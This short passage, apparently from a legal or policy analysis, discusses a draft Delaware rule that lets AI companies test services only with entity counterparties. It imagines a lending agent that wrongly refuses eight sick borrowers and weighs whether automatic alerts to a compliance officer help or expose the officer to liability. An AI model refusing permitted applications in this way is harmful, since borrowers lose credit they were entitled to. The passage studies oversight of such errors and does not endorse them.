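The lender could not use Delaware's test for these borrowers. The draft allows an AIC to test its services only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, explicitly excluding individuals. Lending to small companies might qualify if it did not count as banking.

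Automatic alerts would do the most to inform the officer. In Delaware they would also increase the officer's risk of liability, because the lender would have a dated record of the warning that the agent had refused eight sick borrowers. An officer worried only about lawsuits might therefore resist the alerts unless the law required them. But an officer who paused such refusals the same day would have a strong defence, and the agent would have wrongly refused eight people instead of 2,000.
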